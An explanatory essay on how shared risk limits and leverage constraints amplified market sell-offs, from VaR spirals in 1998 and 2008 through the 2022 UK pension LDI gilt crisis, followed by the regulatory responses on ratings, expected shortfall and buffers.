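The new capital rule was less than a year old when Russia defaulted in August 1998 and LTCM nearly failed. Some observers blamed VaR limits for the rush to sell. Avinash Persaud, head of research at State Street Bank, developed the argument in his prize-winning essay *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000). He pointed out that banks often crowd into the same investments because they struggle to tell good ones from unsustainable ones. If they also use risk systems that respond to market prices, a rise in volatility makes them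 all sell at once. Institutional Investor's *Mass in Motion* explained that even a small rise in volatility could set off sales, since many banks followed the same risk guidelines.

In May 2001 seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, criticized the Basel Committee's proposed Basel II rules. Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) argued in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that VaR models ignore endogenous risk and treat markets like the weather, which does not change when people forecast it. Because traders behave more alike in a crisis, data from before a crisis are a poor guide to what follows.

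Their main example was the yen carry trade. By the summer of 1998, many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets. That October, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as they all tried to exit the trade.

Danielsson, Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand simulated markets in which every trader faces a VaR limit but some are more willing to take risk than others. Without the limit, those most willing to take risk buy when others want to sell, which cushions the fall in prices. The limit restricts these traders most, so the market loses its best buyers when prices are falling. Shocks then move prices further, and the effects last longer. *What happens when you regulate risk?* (Zigrand and Danielsson, 2001) presents a related model in which VaR rules make one kind of systemic crisis less likely, but also make prices more volatile and can leave a market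 with no price at which buyers match sellers.

More disclosure was the usual remedy for such problems, and Grossman had suggested something like it for portfolio insurance. The London group wanted banks to report their positions to regulators, but it thought publishing the totals might make banks behave even more alike.

### Evidence that banks' risks differed

A VaR spiral requires banks to start with similar positions. Jorion tested whether they did, using quarterly reports from 11 large American banks. From 1998 to 2003, the average correlation between changes in their VaR-based capital charges was −0.033, or practically zero. From 1995 to 2003, the average correlation between their trading revenues was 0.163. He concluded that there was no evidence for the claim that banks held similar positions and that VaR systems therefore made markets more volatile.

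*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily trading results and VaR figures from six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Most correlations between the banks' daily trading results were below 0.2, though they were roughly twice as high over five-day periods. Correlations between their VaR figures were negative as often as positive, and this was still true from August to October 1998.

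J.P. Morgan Chase and Bank of America, which held more than two-thirds of the trading assets in Jorion's sample, were an exception to these averages. Their trading revenues had a correlation of 0.709. Jorion also had too few years of data to check whether correlations rose in extreme conditions, which is when a spiral would matter.

VaR figures can also hide simultaneous selling. Suppose volatility doubles and every bank sells half its holdings to stay within its limit. No bank's VaR changes, so a study of VaR would find no common movement even though all the banks sold. The total charge for Jorion's banks rose by only 4.5% between June and September 1998, and he acknowledged that they might have cut their positions as volatility went up.

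Berkowitz and O'Brien's figures suggest that the banks didn't cut their positions by much. If they had sold enough to keep their risk constant, their trading results would have stayed about as volatile as before. Instead, a simple statistical model of those results implied that VaR should have risen by 80% to 250% at four of the banks. The banks' own VaR figures ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher than in the previous three months, so their models probably reacted too slowly to force large sales.

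Later data weaken one part of the reply and support another. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large American banks before and during the 2007–2009 crisis. The banks' VaR figures became very highly correlated during the crisis, so the low correlations of earlier years did not show how the figures would behave in a severe shock. But the figures moved together because they all rose gradually over many months, and O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that such slow changes could cause a violent spiral. The reply therefore holds fairly well for large American commercial banks, but the study provides little evidence about investment banks, hedge funds or banks elsewhere.

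The clearest case of a VaR spiral occurred in Japan in the summer of 2003. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose from under 0.5% in June to about 1.6% in early September, cutting their price by roughly 10%. Japanese banks owned much of the market and measured its risk in similar ways, and many sold as volatility rose. Traders later called this the "VaR shock". GlobalCapital's *The Impact Of Risk Management On The Recent Market Volatility* describes a related problem in the United States that summer. Rising interest rates made mortgage bonds more sensitive to further rises, because fewer homeowners would refinance. This pushed investors over their risk limits and forced them to hedge more.

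### Investment banks in 2007–2009

In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) tested whether banks kept VaR in line with capital, using public reports from five Wall Street investment banks and three large commercial banks. If VaR equals capital, leverage must equal 1/v, where v is the VaR per dollar of assets, so leverage should halve when v doubles.

From 2001 to early 2007, the banks' VaR per dollar of assets stayed within a narrow range. In the crisis it rose more than five standard deviations above its earlier average. Average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed, as the rule of keeping VaR in proportion to capital predicts. The banks shrank instead of simply absorbing the extra risk, when other investors most needed buyers and lenders.

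The rule fits less well over the whole period. For the five investment banks, the estimates imply that leverage fell by 23% to 28% when v doubled, rather than by the 50% the rule predicts. Foresight puts the average leverage of investment banks before the crisis at about 30, so a doubling of v would have taken it to 22 or 23 instead of 15. Average leverage also rose slightly until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, when the crisis was already well under way.

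It is also unclear whether the banks were obeying their own limits or their lenders'. Implied volatility, a measure of risk based on market prices, peaked in December 2008. Because banks calculated VaR from past data, v peaked only in June 2009, after leverage had collapsed. Adrian and Shin offer a model in which lenders set the limit. A bank with too much debt is tempted to gamble, since its lenders bear most of the loss if the gamble fails. Lenders therefore cap its borrowing, and under fairly general conditions the cap keeps the bank's chance of failure constant, exactly as a VaR rule would. If this is right, an investment bank that did not use VaR would still have had to sell.

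A VaR rule does not always make downturns worse. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* sets out conditions under which the rule makes banks' leverage rise in bad times, which softens the effect on lending. The figures for 2008, however, fit the case in which the rule makes a downturn worse.

### How VaR missed UBS's mortgage losses

A VaR limit can also fail by never forcing a sale. The Swiss bank UBS wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. About half of that came from the safest tranches of mortgage CDOs, known as super senior. UBS held $50 billion of these before the crisis. These figures come from the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), which confirmed the main conclusions of UBS's own investigation.

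UBS explained the failure of its VaR model in a report to shareholders in April 2008. The model used a security's credit rating to decide which price history to apply to it. Super senior tranches were rated AAA, and AAA mortgage securities had hardly moved in price over the previous five years, so even large unhedged holdings used little of the bank's VaR limit. UBS had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses on many of its other super senior holdings, and it treated these as fully hedged. The rating agencies' mistake about house prices therefore carried over into the bank's risk figures. UBS called its reliance on VaR "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

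Senior managers at UBS often turned down requests for higher risk limits outside the bond business. But the bank had no firm limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007, because its managers trusted their risk models to control growth. A simple cap on total assets might have protected it better. In late May 2007 the managers of the bond business were still planning an expansion that would have needed much higher VaR limits. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no sign that they had knowingly taken excessive risks to earn bonuses.

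Other banks' models also understated their risks. At the five American banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, losses should have exceeded VaR on 1% of days. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on about 3% to 4% of days at three of the banks, 5% at a fourth and 10% at the fifth.

### Volatility products in February 2018

*Liquidity Black Holes* (Persaud 2002) warned that risk systems that respond to market prices were spreading from banks to other institutions. By 2018 many investment funds adjusted their holdings to keep volatility near a target. When volatility rises, such a fund cuts its holdings in the same proportion as a bank with a VaR limit.

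Some smaller products had a stricter rule. The VIX is an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next 30 days, and investors can trade futures on it. Several exchange-traded products promised each day to deliver a fixed multiple, m, of the return on these futures. For an inverse product, which profits when volatility falls, m is −1. For a leveraged product it might be 2. If the product has assets of A and the futures price rises by a fraction x, it has to buy

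m × (m − 1) × x × A

of futures to restore the multiple. The answer is 2xA for both kinds of product. Suppose each has $100 and futures rise by 20%. The inverse product now has $80 of assets and a short position worth $120, so it has to buy back $40. The leveraged product has $140 of assets and $240 of futures, but it needs $280, so it buys $40 as well. Investors who had made opposite bets thus had to trade in the same direction.

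On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%, and the VIX rose from 17 to 37. Inverse VIX products had to buy VIX futures shortly after the stock market closed. Other traders knew this and bid up the price first, which increased the amount the products had to buy. The largest inverse product, a Credit Suisse note with about $1.9 billion of assets, lost 96% of its value that day, and the bank closed it soon afterwards.

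The products' documents described this rule. As in 1987, traders who anticipated the forced trades made them more expensive. The wider damage was limited, and the S&P 500 stopped falling later that week, about 10% below its January peak. Estimates of how many shares volatility-targeting funds sold vary too much to show how much the funds contributed to the fall.

### The yen and Japanese shares in August 2024

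The yen carry trade had become popular again by 2024, when interest rates were near zero in Japan and above 5% in the United States. In early July a dollar cost about 162 yen, so an investor who borrowed 16.2 billion yen could buy $100 million of American assets. On August 5 the dollar fell as low as about 142 yen, at which point repaying the loan would have cost $114 million. The $14 million loss was more than the investor would have earned in two years from the difference in interest rates.

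The yen had been rising for weeks when the Bank of Japan raised its interest rate to 0.25% on July 31. Weak American employment figures followed on August 2. On Monday, August 5, Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell 12.4%, its worst day since October 1987. The VIX, which had closed at 23 on Friday, briefly passed 65 before New York's stock market opened, then ended the day at 39. The peak overstates the panic, since it partly reflected wide gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices for options that hardly anyone was trading.

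Margin calls and volatility-based limits gave leveraged investors reasons to sell, but nobody has a full record of who sold or why. The size of the carry trade is also uncertain, because much of it involved contracts that do not appear on balance sheets. The Nikkei rose by 10.2% on Tuesday, and the speed of the recovery suggests that forced sales played a large part. On Wednesday a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan said that the bank would not raise interest rates while markets were unstable, which removed one reason for the yen to rise further. No large bank or fund failed, so the sellers' lenders had little cause to panic the way LTCM's lenders had.

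### Limits that work at different speeds

In most of these episodes, the sellers shared a constraint that forced them to trade in the same direction, whatever they thought an asset was worth. The constraint was a VaR limit, a volatility target or the daily rebalancing rule of the VIX products. They also shared some positions, such as Japanese government bonds in 2003 and borrowed yen in 1998 and 2024. UBS is the exception, because its trouble came from a model. Like much of the financial system, it relied on AAA ratings, and it might have stopped buying mortgage securities if its model had used data on the underlying mortgages.

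With more varied risk models, the others would probably still have sold, but at different times. After the five days of 4% moves in the earlier example, a bank that used the RiskMetrics formula would have to sell 55% of its position, while one that used a 250-day average would have to sell 12%. A mixture of the two methods would spread the sales over a longer period. But the bank using the 250-day average would keep most of its position through the worst of a crisis, and the American banks whose VaR figures were slowest to respond in 2007–2009 also had some of the largest losses.

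## The 2022 crisis in UK pension funds' leveraged bond hedges

In September 2022, British pension schemes had to sell government bonds quickly, even though rising interest rates were improving most schemes' finances. Many schemes had borrowed to buy long-dated bonds through a strategy called liability-driven investment (LDI), and when the price of those bonds fell, the schemes needed cash within days. The Bank of England intervened on September 28, buying £19.3 billion of bonds over 13 working days.

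### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy gilts

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members an income for life, which usually rises with inflation. To compare these promises with its current assets, the scheme discounts the future payments at an interest rate. A payment of £100 due in 30 years counts as a liability of £31 at a rate of 4%, but £74 at 1%. When long-term rates fall, the scheme's liabilities grow even though it owes the same pensions.

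Two sets of rules made employers care about these swings. FRS 17, an accounting standard published in 2000, made companies show pension deficits on their balance sheets, measured with current bond yields. The Pensions Act 2004 requires a scheme's trustees to agree a plan with the employer to close any deficit. Many schemes measured their deficits using the yields on gilts (UK government bonds), so a fall in yields could oblige the employer to pay in more money. Long-dated gilts, like the liabilities, rise in value when yields fall. Index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, match the liabilities most closely.

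Many schemes could not afford enough gilts to match all their liabilities. *With Leverage Comes Responsibility* (Hall, 2023) describes a small scheme with £150 of assets and liabilities that behave like £200 of long-dated gilts. The scheme puts £100 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £100 and buys £200 of gilts. It invests the other £50 in assets that should earn more than gilts and gradually close the gap. Hall was a member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the financial system.

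More than 40% of pension schemes were in deficit in August 2021, and by 2022 liability-driven investment (LDI) strategies covered over £1 trillion, according to a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor (Cunliffe, 2022).

### A one-point rise in yields

Suppose an LDI fund has £100 of capital and £200 of debt, so its leverage is 3. A 20-year gilt loses roughly 20% of its price for each percentage-point rise in its yield, a rule of thumb from Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*

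| | Gilts | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £300 | £200 | £100 | 3 |
| After yields rise by one point | £240 | £200 | £40 | 6 |
| If the pension scheme then adds £40 | £240 | £160 | £80 | 3 |
| If the fund sells £120 of gilts instead | £120 | £80 | £40 | 3 |

The lender requires collateral worth at least as much as its £200 loan, but the gilts it holds have fallen in value from £200 to £160, so it calls for another £40. The fund can hand over some of its other gilts, but a second one-point rise in yields would wipe out its capital. To get back to leverage of 3, it needs £40 in cash from the pension scheme. Otherwise it has to sell £120 of gilts, half of what it has left. If many funds do this at once, yields rise further.

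### September 22 to October 14

The 30-year gilt yield was about 1.2% at the start of 2022 and had risen far above that by September. On Thursday, September 22, the Bank of England raised its interest rate and confirmed plans to start selling some of the gilts it had bought since 2009. Long-term yields rose by about 0.2 percentage points that day.

On Friday, Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister in Liz Truss's new government, announced large tax cuts in the so-called mini-budget. The government raised its planned gilt sales for the financial year from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion, according to NIESR (2024), a research institute. Long-term yields rose by another 0.3 percentage points, the pound fell by about 4% against the dollar, and LDI managers gave the Bank their first warnings.

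The 30-year yield rose by about 0.5 percentage points on Monday. The managers' warnings, taken at face value, now implied at least £50 billion of extra sales in a part of the market where about £12 billion changed hands on a normal day. Yields fell on Tuesday morning, then rose by 0.67 percentage points by evening. Several managers told the Bank that some funds' debts would soon exceed their assets and that those funds would probably have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to them would then have taken the gilts and probably sold them.

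The danger was greatest in pooled funds, which manage money for many small schemes together. They made up only 10% to 15% of the LDI market, according to *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022), a speech by another Bank official. A large scheme usually had its own portfolio, so a manager who needed cash had to ask only one client. A pooled fund typically had more than 20 clients and gave them a week or two to pay, and trustees often had to approve the transfer first. No scheme could lose more than it had put in, so some might refuse to pay or wait to see whether the others did. Many pooled funds also borrowed more, with leverage of up to 5 and sometimes higher.

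Other investors could have bought the gilts. Hedge funds had bet on higher yields and made large profits that week, but they appear to have waited in the hope of buying at the lowest price (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, *Fire sales of safe assets*, 2024).

Late on Wednesday morning, the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts every working day until October 14, up to a total of £65 billion. The 30-year yield, which had passed 5%, fell by more than a point that day. Full Fact's *The Bank of England hasn’t already spent £65 billion following mini-Budget* corrected some people's belief that the Bank had already spent the full amount. In its first six auctions, the Bank bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion of gilts offered.

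The Bank had not offered to buy index-linked gilts, and LDI funds owned a lot of them. On Monday, October 10, the yield on 30-year index-linked gilts rose by 0.63 percentage points. That day the Bank doubled its daily limit to £10 billion, which raised the theoretical ceiling to £90 billion. On Tuesday it began to buy index-linked gilts too. In total, the Bank bought £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked ones, according to a second letter, Cunliffe (2022).

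The purchases ended on October 14 as planned. Truss dismissed Kwarteng the same day, and his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts on October 17. According to Breeden, LDI funds raised over £40 billion and sold over £30 billion of gilts while the Bank was buying. Some schemes still had not found the cash, and their funds sold heavily on the last day. Hall thought it understandable that schemes could not raise money in the four days before the Bank stepped in, but he blamed poor planning if they still could not after another 13 working days.

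The Bank had sold all the gilts by January 2023. It made a profit of about £4 billion, according to the economist Julian Jessop.

### How much of the fall came from LDI selling?

Pinter and colleagues used records of almost every gilt trade to separate the effect of LDI selling from that of the mini-budget. They compared pairs of gilts that had very similar maturities and traded within the same hour, but that LDI funds had owned in different amounts before the crisis. News about government borrowing should affect both gilts in a pair equally, so any extra fall in the one that LDI funds owned more of probably came from their selling. This extra fall peaked at 6.87%. It had disappeared by the end of October, which suggests the sellers had no special information about what the gilts were worth.

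They concluded from this that LDI selling caused at least half of the total fall in prices and that fiscal policy probably caused the rest. The comparison is convincing, but the inference from a 7% fall to half of the total is rough. By their rule of thumb, a 7% fall in price corresponds to a rise in yield of about 0.35 percentage points, while the 30-year yield rose by 1.3 points in Breeden's account and 1.6 in Cunliffe's. LDI selling must also have lowered the price of gilts that the funds did not own, which the comparison leaves out. That effect could explain the gap, but nobody has measured it well.

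The volume of sales looks too small to explain the rise in gilt yields. Turko and Preston (2026), in *How elastic is the gilt market?*, estimate that selling 1% of all gilts raises the ten-year yield by about 0.032 percentage points. LDI funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the mini-budget, less than 2% of the £1.4 trillion traded market. By that estimate, their sales would have raised the yield by about 0.06 percentage points. Leland and Rubinstein similarly argued that portfolio insurers sold too little to explain the 1987 crash.

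But an average over many years is a poor guide to that week. The funds were selling mainly long-dated and index-linked gilts, which have fewer buyers, and dealers were reluctant to take on more risk. Bank Underground's *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024) describes a model in which LDI sales have no effect on prices if other institutions can trade freely against them, but a large effect if they cannot. Investors also knew that far more selling was coming, and their fear of it probably did more damage than the sales themselves. Only about 30% of the £25 billion of sales came in the first five days. The 30-year yield then fell by more than a percentage point in a day, when the Bank had bought very little and the government had not yet changed its fiscal plans.

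Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) found in *LASH Risk and Interest Rates* that institutions whose hedges could require more cash sold more gilts in the crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in such sales raised yields by 0.66 percentage points over 16 days. Truss cited an earlier version to argue that LDI was the primary cause of the rise in yields, but a former Bank official rejected that claim in Central Banking's *BoE and bond vigilantes ‘not responsible for 2022 gilts crisis’*. The 0.66-point estimate is the effect of a difference in sales, so it does not show how much of the total rise LDI caused.

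### A hedge that worked but needed cash

In 2022, UK pension schemes had to find collateral even though their finances were stable or improving, whereas LTCM's lenders had asked for collateral in 1998 because the fund was losing money.

Suppose a scheme has liabilities of £300 and assets of £250, with £100 of the assets in the LDI fund from the earlier example. Its deficit is £50. After yields rise by a point, its liabilities are £240 and its assets £190, so the deficit is still £50 and the hedge has worked. Most schemes had hedged only part of their liabilities, so their deficits shrank when yields rose. But a fall in liabilities produces no cash, and a lender won't accept it as collateral.

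A forced sale can turn this harmless change into a real loss. If the fund sells £120 of gilts and yields then return to their old level, the scheme's liabilities go back to £300, but its remaining gilts gain only £30, so the deficit grows to £80.

Alfaro and colleagues call this liquidity after solvency hedging, or LASH, risk. An early example is the German company Metallgesellschaft, which had promised customers fuel at fixed prices for years ahead and hedged with derivatives. When energy prices fell in 1993, the promises became cheaper to keep, but the company faced ruinous margin calls on the hedge. In Britain, when this risk was at its highest, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would have required pension funds and insurers to find almost as much cash as they held in total.

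The schemes had plenty of other assets. Pinter and colleagues calculate that the debts of LDI funds were at most 15% to 20% of the combined assets of the funds and the schemes behind them. They blame the separation between funds and schemes, and illustrate it with a scheme that has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. If the scheme could borrow £50 itself, a 20% fall in price would leave it with £120 of gilts against £50 of debt, so the loan would still be well covered. If it instead put £30 into an LDI fund that borrowed £120, the same fall would leave the fund with £120 of gilts and £120 of debt. The scheme would still have £70 elsewhere, but the fund's lender would have no claim on it.

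British rules allow pension schemes to borrow only temporarily, so most could not have chosen the safer arrangement.

### Fiscal policy, consultants and regulators

Kwarteng said that the Bank's intervention had "nothing to do" with his tax measures, which Channel 4 contrasted with a senior Bank economist's remarks days earlier. Wilkins (2024), a speech by an FPC member, treats the mini-budget as the trigger and LDI as the amplifier. This fits the timing better than blaming either one alone. By October 17, after most of the tax cuts had been cancelled and the forced selling had ended, the British 30-year yield was 0.60 points above its September 22 level, compared with rises of 0.35 points in the United States and 0.42 in Germany. Most of the specifically British rise had reversed, but fiscal policy and forced selling had eased at about the same time, so we can't tell from these figures how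 much each contributed.

Other critics blamed the consultants who advise trustees. A few large consulting firms had recommended LDI to much of the industry, and in February 2023 a House of Lords committee called for the government to regulate these firms. Their advice was similar partly because their clients had the same problem, and it was sound advice on hedging. Hall argued that trustees need a plan for raising cash quickly as well as a suitable hedge. He said both trustees and consultants should consider whether a scheme that can't raise cash quickly should use leverage at all.

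Regulators had some warning. In 2017 the clothing retailer Next told the Bank that higher interest rates might force LDI funds to sell assets, though it considered the risk fairly low. In 2018 the FPC tested whether the pension schemes that used the most derivatives could meet margin calls after a one-percentage-point rise in rates. It did not test the LDI funds themselves, as Cunliffe confirmed to Parliament (Pensions Expert, *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*). Responsibility was also split between one British regulator for the schemes and another for the managers, and most of the funds were based abroad, many in Ireland.

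In the regulators' defense, the 30-year yield never rose by more than 0.29 percentage points in a day between 2000 and September 2022. But the funds had become weaker before the crisis, and regulators could have seen this if they had collected the figures. The Central Bank of Ireland estimates that the typical Irish-based LDI fund could have survived a rise in yields of about 3.25 percentage points at the end of 2021, but only 2.25 by June 2022. Yields rose over those months, and managers let leverage rise with them instead of asking clients for money.

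Green House Think Tank blames the crisis on the Pensions Act 2004 and on negligence by the Bank of England. The law pushed schemes toward gilts, but it did not require them to borrow or to keep so little cash.

Several people in the industry denied that pension schemes had been close to a general collapse. They were probably right. The schemes would have lost their hedges and their money in the LDI funds but kept their other assets. The Bank's main concern was the gilt market, because gilt yields affect the cost of mortgages and company loans.

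### Buffers and emergency loans

Regulators responded by setting a minimum yield buffer, where the buffer is the rise in yields that would wipe out an LDI fund's capital. If gilts lose 20% of their price for each percentage point rise in yields, the buffer is roughly 5 divided by the fund's leverage, or 1.7 points at leverage of 3 and 2.5 points at leverage of 2.

In March 2023 the FPC recommended a buffer of at least 2.5 percentage points, plus extra for day-to-day movements, and said schemes should be able to deliver collateral within five days. Regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds are based, had been asking for 3 to 4 points since November 2022, and in 2024 both countries made 3 points a formal minimum.

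A strict minimum buffer could give funds a new reason to sell bonds, because every rise in yields uses up some of the buffer. The Irish rule therefore lets a fund's monthly average buffer fall below 3 percentage points in one month out of four, and the central bank can suspend the rule in a crisis.

In January 2025 the Bank of England also opened a new lending facility for pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds. The Bank can activate it when the gilt market is in serious trouble, lending them cash against their gilts so that they don't have to sell. In 2022 the Bank bought gilts instead. Its markets director, Andrew Hauser, explained that loans to LDI funds would have increased their leverage, and that pension schemes were not ready to borrow and pass on the money quickly. The new facility removes some of the delay because users sign up in advance. It is better suited to a scheme that owns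 gilts but is short of cash than to a fund that has nearly run out of capital.

Pinter and colleagues would focus less on leverage and more on faster transfers between schemes and their funds. They accept that buffers help while schemes make those changes.

### Gilt sell-offs since 2022

The first test came in the spring of 2023, when the yield on 30-year index-linked gilts rose by 0.82 points in about two months. Some LDI funds asked their clients for money much earlier than in 2022. On September 2, 2025, the 30-year gilt yield reached 5.7%, well above its 2022 peak, without a similar panic (AJ Bell, *Three years after the mini-Budget, why isn’t the market panicking*, 2025).

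Yields rose again in 2026 after war broke out in the Middle East. Among Irish LDI funds, those with buffers below 3.5 points held almost none of the gilts in February and 20% in April, but no fund had reported a monthly average buffer below 3 points. In September gilt yields reached their highest level since 1998, according to Investment Week's *What the government bond sell-off means for UK investors* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, found that the gilt market had continued to work well.

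The buffers helped. The Central Bank of Ireland estimates that after a sudden rise in yields of 1.5 percentage points, Irish LDI funds would have needed £48 billion to rebuild their buffers in June 2022, but only £9 billion in September 2025. The funds have also shrunk, from just over 10% of the gilt market in 2019 to just over 5% in 2025, partly because higher yields closed many schemes' deficits, so those schemes no longer needed to borrow. Later rises in yields also seem to have been slower than the one in 2022, which gave schemes time to move money.

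Gilts may still be vulnerable to other forced sellers. Turko and Preston find that investors have become much less responsive to price over the past few decades, so a sale of a given size now moves yields about three times as much. The Bank warns in its November report that hedge funds, many of which use similar strategies in several countries' bonds, still have high leverage.

### The comparison with life insurers

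The pension schemes held similar positions. At the peak in December 2020, Irish-based LDI funds alone owned almost 22% of all index-linked gilts. More varied models would hardly have changed this, because schemes with similar pension obligations need similar bonds to match them.

Many risk managers and regulators also shared a model. They assumed, based on the same two decades of data, that yields would not rise by more than a percentage point in a few days. If they had allowed for a larger rise, funds would have borrowed less or kept more cash, and fewer would have had to sell.

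The shared constraint mattered most. LDI funds had to restore their capital within days, and the pension schemes that owned them could not send money that fast. British life insurers had similar assets and similar long-term promises, and they faced the same rise in yields. They came under much less stress because they had borrowed on their own balance sheets, where all their assets backed the debt.

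## How regulators responded to shared models after 2008

Britain's buffers for LDI funds came after more than a decade of broader reforms. After the 2008 crisis, governments tried to get investors to rely less on rating agencies, and banks to rely less on data from calm years in their risk models. They also wanted to identify heavy borrowers sooner. Many of the reforms replaced private models with a common standard, such as one formula for every bank. A common standard makes banks easier to compare and gives them less room to choose a model that understates their risk, but it also encourages them to make the same choices.

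### Rules without ratings

During the subprime crisis, one rating agency's downgrade of a security could raise the capital requirement of every bank that held it. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, ordered federal agencies to delete credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge risk.

For tranches of loan pools, American bank regulators wrote a formula. It starts with K, the capital that a bank would need for the whole pool as a share of its value, and W, the share of the loans that are seriously overdue:

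Kₐ = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W.

A bank needs a dollar of capital for every dollar it invests in a tranche that absorbs only losses below Kₐ. The requirement drops quickly above that level. Suppose a tranche absorbs losses between 10% and 20% on a pool of ordinary loans, for which K is 8%. If none of the loans are overdue, the bank needs about $22 of capital for every $100 of the tranche. If 10% of them are overdue, Kₐ rises to 12.2% and the bank needs about $66.

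Issuers can't shop around for a lenient result, because the formula uses facts about the loans. But every American bank has to use it, so a national wave of missed payments would raise the charge for all of them at once, as a downgrade once did. The formula also doesn't include house prices, so loans made at the top of a boom look safe until the borrowers fall behind.

Section 939A did not cover insurers, which state governments regulate, and insurers' capital rules still use ratings for most bonds. In 2009, the state regulators hired the bond manager PIMCO to estimate the losses on each home-mortgage security, so the rules for these securities now relied on a single model nationwide instead of three rating agencies' models.

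The three big rating agencies lost little business. By the SEC's count, they still accounted for about 95% of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s, although smaller rivals had gained market share in asset-backed securities. Issuers still pay for most ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Assigning agencies at random would have stopped issuers from picking the most lenient one, but it would not have improved the agencies' models.

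Two episodes showed how much markets still relied on the rating agencies. Dodd-Frank made it easier to sue the agencies over ratings quoted in a prospectus, so in July 2010 they refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required many prospectuses for asset-backed securities to include those ratings, so new issues stalled until the SEC waived the requirement. In the spring of 2020, the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds its emergency programs could buy. This was legal because Section 939A applied only to regulations, but the decision suggests that the Fed had no substitute ready when it needed to act quickly.

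The European Union kept credit ratings in its bank rules and regulated the rating agencies instead. A single European authority has supervised the agencies since 2011, and issuers of structured securities need ratings from two agencies. A 2013 law also made issuers change agencies every four years, but only for securities built from other securitizations, such as mortgage CDOs, which hardly anyone was still issuing.

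### From VaR to expected shortfall

Banks' VaR models had produced capital charges far too low to cover the losses of 2007 and 2008. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a charge for stressed VaR, which applies the price movements of a very bad year, often 2008, to the bank's current portfolio.

Suppose a bank's ordinary VaR is $2 million and its stressed VaR is $6 million. If volatility doubles, the ordinary figure rises to $4 million and the stressed one stays the same. Their sum rises by 25%, from $8 million to $10 million, instead of doubling. A bank that is short of capital then has less reason to sell, although its internal trading limits may still depend on ordinary VaR alone.

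Neither figure measures how large losses beyond VaR might be. In 2016 the Committee decided to replace both with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, also calculated for a period of stress. Suppose a trade has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. Its expected shortfall is 0.8 / 2.5 × $100 million, or $32 million.

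Replacing 99% VaR with expected shortfall makes almost no difference if returns follow a bell curve, because expected shortfall is then 2.34 times volatility and 99% VaR is 2.33 times. The change matters for trades that rarely lose money but can lose a lot, such as the mortgage tranches that UBS held. But it would not have saved UBS by itself, because the price history in the bank's model contained no large loss to average.

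The Committee also doubted whether banks' models were comparable. In 2013 it published the results of an exercise in which 15 large banks calculated capital charges for the same hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the charges ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the difference arose because national supervisors set different multipliers.

Most regulators saw this spread as a defect. Some of it may have been useful, since banks that measure risk differently are less likely to reach their limits on the same day. But a bank might also report €13 million because it wanted a low capital charge, and the exercise could not distinguish this from honest disagreement. European law requires supervisors to compare banks' models every year and investigate outliers, but also to avoid pushing banks toward preferred methods or causing herd behavior. That is hard in practice,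 because only outliers have to explain their figures, which gives banks a reason to stay close to the average. The Totem service had a similar effect on CDO prices.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, must be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. This floor leaves more variety than a single compulsory formula would, because banks above it can still use different models. For a bank below it, though, the standard formulas determine how much capital an extra trade requires.

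### The relief of March 2020

The Covid-19 market turmoil tested an older part of the rules, the multiplier that turns a bank's VaR into its capital charge. The multiplier rises in steps from 3 to 4 as losses exceed VaR on more days, reaching 4 at ten days in a year. In March 2020 some banks had several such days within weeks. The higher multiplier would have raised their charges by up to a third while VaR itself was also rising.

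The European Central Bank reduced an extra multiplier of its own in April, and in June the EU allowed supervisors to disregard breaches the pandemic had caused. British regulators let banks offset the increase elsewhere.

This was probably the right decision, since a sudden rise in capital charges could have forced banks to sell assets or stop making markets. But the multiplier was supposed to penalize banks for poor models. Banks now have reason to expect supervisors to suspend the penalty whenever many of them incur it together, which makes it safer for a bank to have the same model errors as its rivals.

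### The American capital rules in 2026

The United States still had not adopted the Basel Committee's final package by early December 2026. Regulators proposed a version in 2023, met strong opposition and issued a softer one in March 2026. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), a standard formula would become the default for trading risk. A bank could use its own models only with its supervisor's permission, which would depend on how well the models worked for each trading desk. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, explains that the largest banks would mostly stop using internal models for loans.

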